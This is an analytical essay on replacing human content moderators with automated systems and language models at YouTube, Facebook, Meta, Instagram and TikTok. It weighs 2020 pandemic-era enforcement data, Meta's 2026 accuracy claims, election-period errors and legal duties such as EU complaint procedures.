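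YouTube normally had software flag videos and people check many of them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that when the company lost most of that human checking, it let software remove flagged videos unchecked. This meant taking down more harmless videos, but limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have left more harmful ones up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

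| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,500 | About 160,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal counts come from a September 2020 article by Gutelle, the appeal counts from Gutelle's article of the month before, and the figure of 160,000 reinstatements from Search Engine Journal. Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters but won twice as often in the second, so the share of removals that were wrong probably rose a good deal. The size of the increase is hard to estimate. YouTube mostly stopped giving channels a strike, a penalty that can lead to a ban, for videos that no person had reviewed, so creators had less reason to appeal. It also assigned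 extra staff to appeals, who may have caught more mistakes.

According to YouTube, reviewers in an ordinary quarter cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. The 5.3 million additional removals in the second quarter therefore probably included many videos that a reviewer would have left up.

*Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) describes a different loss at Facebook, as Meta was then called. The company relied heavily on people to review self-injury and child exploitation content, and with fewer reviewers it acted on less of it. Figures for the following quarter, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020), help separate the effect of the reviewers' absence from other causes, because many of them were back at work by then. Gizmodo supplies some of the earlier figures.

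| Posts acted on, 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | About 1 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

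Instagram's action against self-injury content fell by almost 80% and recovered within a quarter. The fall and recovery are hard to explain without the reviewers, although better software may have contributed to the recovery. If people were posting such content at a steady rate, Instagram left up about a million posts it would normally have acted on, though Rosen says the company still dealt with the most harmful content first.

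Hate speech followed a different pattern. Facebook had just extended its automated tools to more languages, including Spanish and Arabic, and the numbers stayed high after the reviewers came back. Someone who looked only at the first two quarters might have concluded that sending reviewers home more than doubled hate speech detection.

The reviewers' absence coincided with other changes. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* mentions record traffic and an epidemic of misinformation, and LAist reported that platforms were also tightening enforcement against misinformation. More posts and stricter enforcement would have produced more removals and more appeals even with every reviewer at work. The 2020 figures are therefore much better evidence of which kinds of content depended on human reviewers than of how many errors their absence caused.

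Some of those errors were serious. *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (2020), a press article reposted by the Hungarian government, describes platforms closing the accounts of scores of Syrian activists overnight, often without a right of appeal. Campaigners in Syria used social media to document possible war crimes.

Facebook also lost much of its ability to detect its own mistakes, because that work depended on the people it had sent home. It could not always offer appeals, and it stopped estimating prevalence (the share of views that go to posts that break the rules) for nudity and violent content.

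By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. According to Gutelle, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that machines could not be as precise as people, who were especially useful for reviewing hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. In April of that year, EFF had argued that automated moderation must be temporary. In July 2026, York and McSherry titled their EFF article on the same subject *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

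### Meta's move to language models

In May 2025 Meta reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". It was also using them to screen out some posts that almost certainly broke no rule, so that reviewers could focus on the rest (WYSU (2025)). That December it reported that a newer model had outperformed both its existing software and its reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

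On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a much larger change. "Over the next few years", it would introduce more advanced AI wherever the AI consistently outperformed current methods, and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these contractors. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against account bans and reports to the police.

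The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), language models had taken over about half of review requests by June, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of 2026. Contractors whose agreements Meta did not renew were the first to lose work (heise online).

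The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the expected savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive. It could be right, since a better system can also save money, but the savings are a reason to want good evidence about quality. Meta's managers have overestimated AI elsewhere. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a company-wide plan to replace employees' work with AI agents. Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of that plan when the technology did not work as well as expected.

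In November 2026 Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the change in moderation had been a mess, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said staff were working in "skeleton teams", and one found that whole teams they needed to consult no longer existed. They also said the software misread nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly took down posts. Mistakes had become harder to fix, they said, even for users who knew someone at the company.

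The insiders are anonymous, some may fear for their jobs, and they gave no error rates. But they see cases that outsiders do not, and two of their complaints are easy to believe, because a disbanded team can't correct mistakes and Meta's software has long had more trouble with some languages than others.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta answers the criticism with its latest tests, in which the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. If that is right, the models reduce both wrongful enforcement and missed violations, which moving a threshold cannot do.

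It is not entirely clear whether the 13% reduction applies to the number of wrongful removals or to the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong, which is roughly Meta's overall rate. The models would find 990 real violations where the reviewers found 900. If the reduction applies to the number, the models would make 87 wrongful removals. If it applies to the share, 8.7% of their removals would be wrong, or about 94, because the models also remove more posts. Either result would be a fairly modest improvement.

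The average matters more than the definition because it can hide differences between kinds of content. In the early tests that Meta described in March, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If those tests are comparable with the later ones, results for other kinds of content must have improved by less than 13% on average, and some may have got worse.

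Models can also make fewer mistakes than people on average while making more in some languages. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the models make twice as many as people in languages that account for 5% of cases. The models would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall if they made 19% fewer in the other languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, but it has not published accuracy figures for each language.

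Meta says it compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If those reviewers supplied the correct answers for the test, the people who made more mistakes than the AI were presumably ordinary front-line staff. Making fewer mistakes than a contractor who has half a minute per post has some value, but it doesn't show that the AI would do better than the same contractor given five minutes and the whole conversation. The models also learned from reviewers' past decisions, so they may have picked up the misreadings of the people who set the test.

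The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and has told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Test results for one model do not carry over to another, and Meta's statement does not name the model it tested.

Meta could settle most of this question by publishing the model's and the reviewers' results for each rule and language, along with the number of cases, the model's name and the time reviewers had. An outside panel should audit the figures, using a sample that includes posts that both the model and the reviewers left up. Reliably distinguishing a 10% error rate from an 8.7% one takes about 8,000 decisions each from the model and the reviewers. Meta can easily gather that many in Spanish, but probably not for every rule in Estonian. The Oversight Board is well placed to ask for these results as part of its inquiry into language models.

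#### The published error rates

Meta's regular reports provide a rough check that gives the company some support. While language models were taking over about half of review requests, the share of removals that were correct stayed just above 90% on Facebook. On Instagram, it rose from more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by the end of June 2026, according to Meta. Instagram's figure should have fallen if the models were wrongly removing far more posts than people had.

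But the models may not be the reason precision rose. Precision also rises when a platform acts only on the clearest cases, and Meta had begun to require more confidence before some removals in 2025. The worldwide average can improve even if precision falls in one language. Precision also doesn't measure how many violations a platform misses.

For those, the best available figure is prevalence, which was stable for most kinds of content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models. But Meta had announced in March that it would also use AI to measure prevalence, beginning with its next reports. If the measuring model and the moderating model miss the same posts, those posts will be missing from both the statistics and the review queue. Meta should ask people to label part of each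 sample without the AI's help and publish both estimates.

### Mistakes during the 2026 elections

The best-known errors of autumn 2026 are weaker evidence about reviewers than they look. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action. Meta's spokesman first blamed an unusually high rate of activity. The next day he wrote that security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. Wallace also reports that the page of a Senate candidate in Florida was wrongly restricted.

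If Meta's second explanation is correct, the No Kings suspension came from a system that looks for suspicious behaviour, not from language models judging posts. Meta may never have had a reviewer checking that system's suspensions. The case still supports adding one for established accounts, because an appeal that takes two days is useless to an organiser whose event ends that evening.

In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October, two weeks before the runoff, that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. One of its examples was a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner", which Meta's software had translated as "future president". Replacing moderators did not cause that translation error. The campaign's other complaint, that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts, is more relevant to whether reviewers can be removed.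 The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors.

Wrongful account bans are more relevant to whether reviewers can be removed. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI. Meta says that people make the final decision on these appeals, but AI may turn away many users before their case counts as an appeal that needs a final decision. Until Meta publishes how many ban appeals people decided, its promise to keep people for the most important decisions is hard to rely on.

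### TikTok's cuts in London

In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that former moderators are fighting back. One of them, Lynda Ouazar, worked at TikTok for three years. She calls moderators the "front line" and says they deal with the pornography, terrorism and child abuse that the software misses.

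TikTok's high rate of automated removals is a poor argument for needing fewer reviewers. The company points out that automated tools already make more than 97% of its removals, but it removed over 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, so the remaining 3% could be as many as 5.6 million videos, and they are likely to be the harder ones. The figure also leaves out every harmless video that a reviewer decided to keep. And the percentage rises whenever reviewers leave, so it would reach 100% if TikTok dismissed them all.

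Ouazar's account doesn't settle the matter either. As a former moderator, she has seen what gets past the software, but she can't know how much of it a newer model would catch. More useful evidence comes from TikTok's own engineers, whose labelling system saved about three times as much human labour on inappropriate promotions as on sexually suggestive videos. Cuts based on that evidence would remove many more reviewers from some teams than from others.

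### What carries over from 2020

| | 2020 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the withdrawal | Health emergency | Company's choice, with large savings |
| Replacement | Existing classifiers, some with lower thresholds | Language models, which handle context much better |
| Time to prepare | Days or weeks | Months of testing |
| Evidence of harm | More successful appeals; a collapse in action against self-injury | Individual cases and staff accounts; stable published averages |
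| Way back | Reviewers were still employed | Contracts have ended and some teams no longer exist |

Mohan's view that machines are less precise than people is no longer true in general. The classifiers of 2020 struggled with satire and changing slang, and current models are much better at both. The list of topics that needed people in 2020 is also out of date, since a model that can follow a conversation may recognise a suicidal post that an older classifier would have missed. The 2020 figures are therefore a poor reason to keep every reviewer today, because they compare people with obsolete software.

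A platform without reviewers still has to handle doubtful cases. YouTube removed them and made more wrongful removals. Instagram acted on far fewer self-injury posts and probably missed more violations. Better models leave fewer doubtful cases, but a company that withdraws reviewers should decide beforehand, for each rule, whether to remove the rest or leave them up. Removing doubtful posts may be right for child abuse images but would be a bad default for political speech.

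A company also needs some reviewers to check whether the replacement works, as Facebook found when it lost its prevalence estimates. It doesn't need many. Suppose a model starts handling 100,000 harassment reports a day in Portuguese. At two minutes a report, reviewing them all would take about 780 employees, on the assumptions in the earlier staffing example. Sending a random 2% to reviewers who can't see the model's answer would take about 16. These reviewers would notice if the model started misreading a new insult, and their decisions would provide fresh training data.

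However, sixteen people could not take over if the model failed. In 2020 YouTube could call back reviewers who knew its rules, and it still took about six months to begin doing so on any scale. Meta would have to find and train new contractors. That is a good reason to withdraw reviewers from one rule and one language at a time, and to keep the old team under contract until error rates have stayed low for several months, through an election or some other event that changes what people post. Keeping the team for that period costs far less than keeping everyone indefinitely.

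By this standard, Meta can probably justify removing reviewers from adult solicitation cases, where it reports large reductions in both kinds of error. It has not published enough to justify removing them for threats or for smaller languages.

### Duties that remain after the cuts

None of the main platform laws forbids a company from dismissing its front-line reviewers. But EU law requires people to be involved at several points, above all when users complain, and dismissing reviewers can make those duties harder to meet. Appeals to YouTube nearly doubled in one quarter of 2020. A company that replaces front-line reviewers and shrinks its complaints team at the same time could face twice the complaints with fewer people to decide them. Facebook did not always offer appeals in 2020, but a company could not respond that way in the EU now, because the Digital Services Act guarantees users there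 a complaint procedure.

Removing reviewers can add requirements under data protection law. If a person used to take part in decisions that seriously affect users, and software now makes them alone, the company needs a legal basis for automated decisions that it did not need before. It should check that it has one before the reviewers leave.

In its preliminary finding on scam advertisements, the European Commission suggested better-resourced reviewers as one remedy. Meta had presented its new AI as a success in this area, reporting in March that one of its systems had cut views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Even if that fall is real progress, it can still leave far too many scams.

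Brazil's electoral court responded within days, ordering Meta on 15 October to treat both presidential candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Four days later it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that Meta had not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI treats content about each candidate. On 21 October federal prosecutors filed a separate civil suit over arbitrary blocks and restrictions. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

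These orders concerned equal treatment, and the court did not tell Meta how many reviewers to employ. Meta itself brought people back into the process. One of the 17 measures it described to the court was human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.
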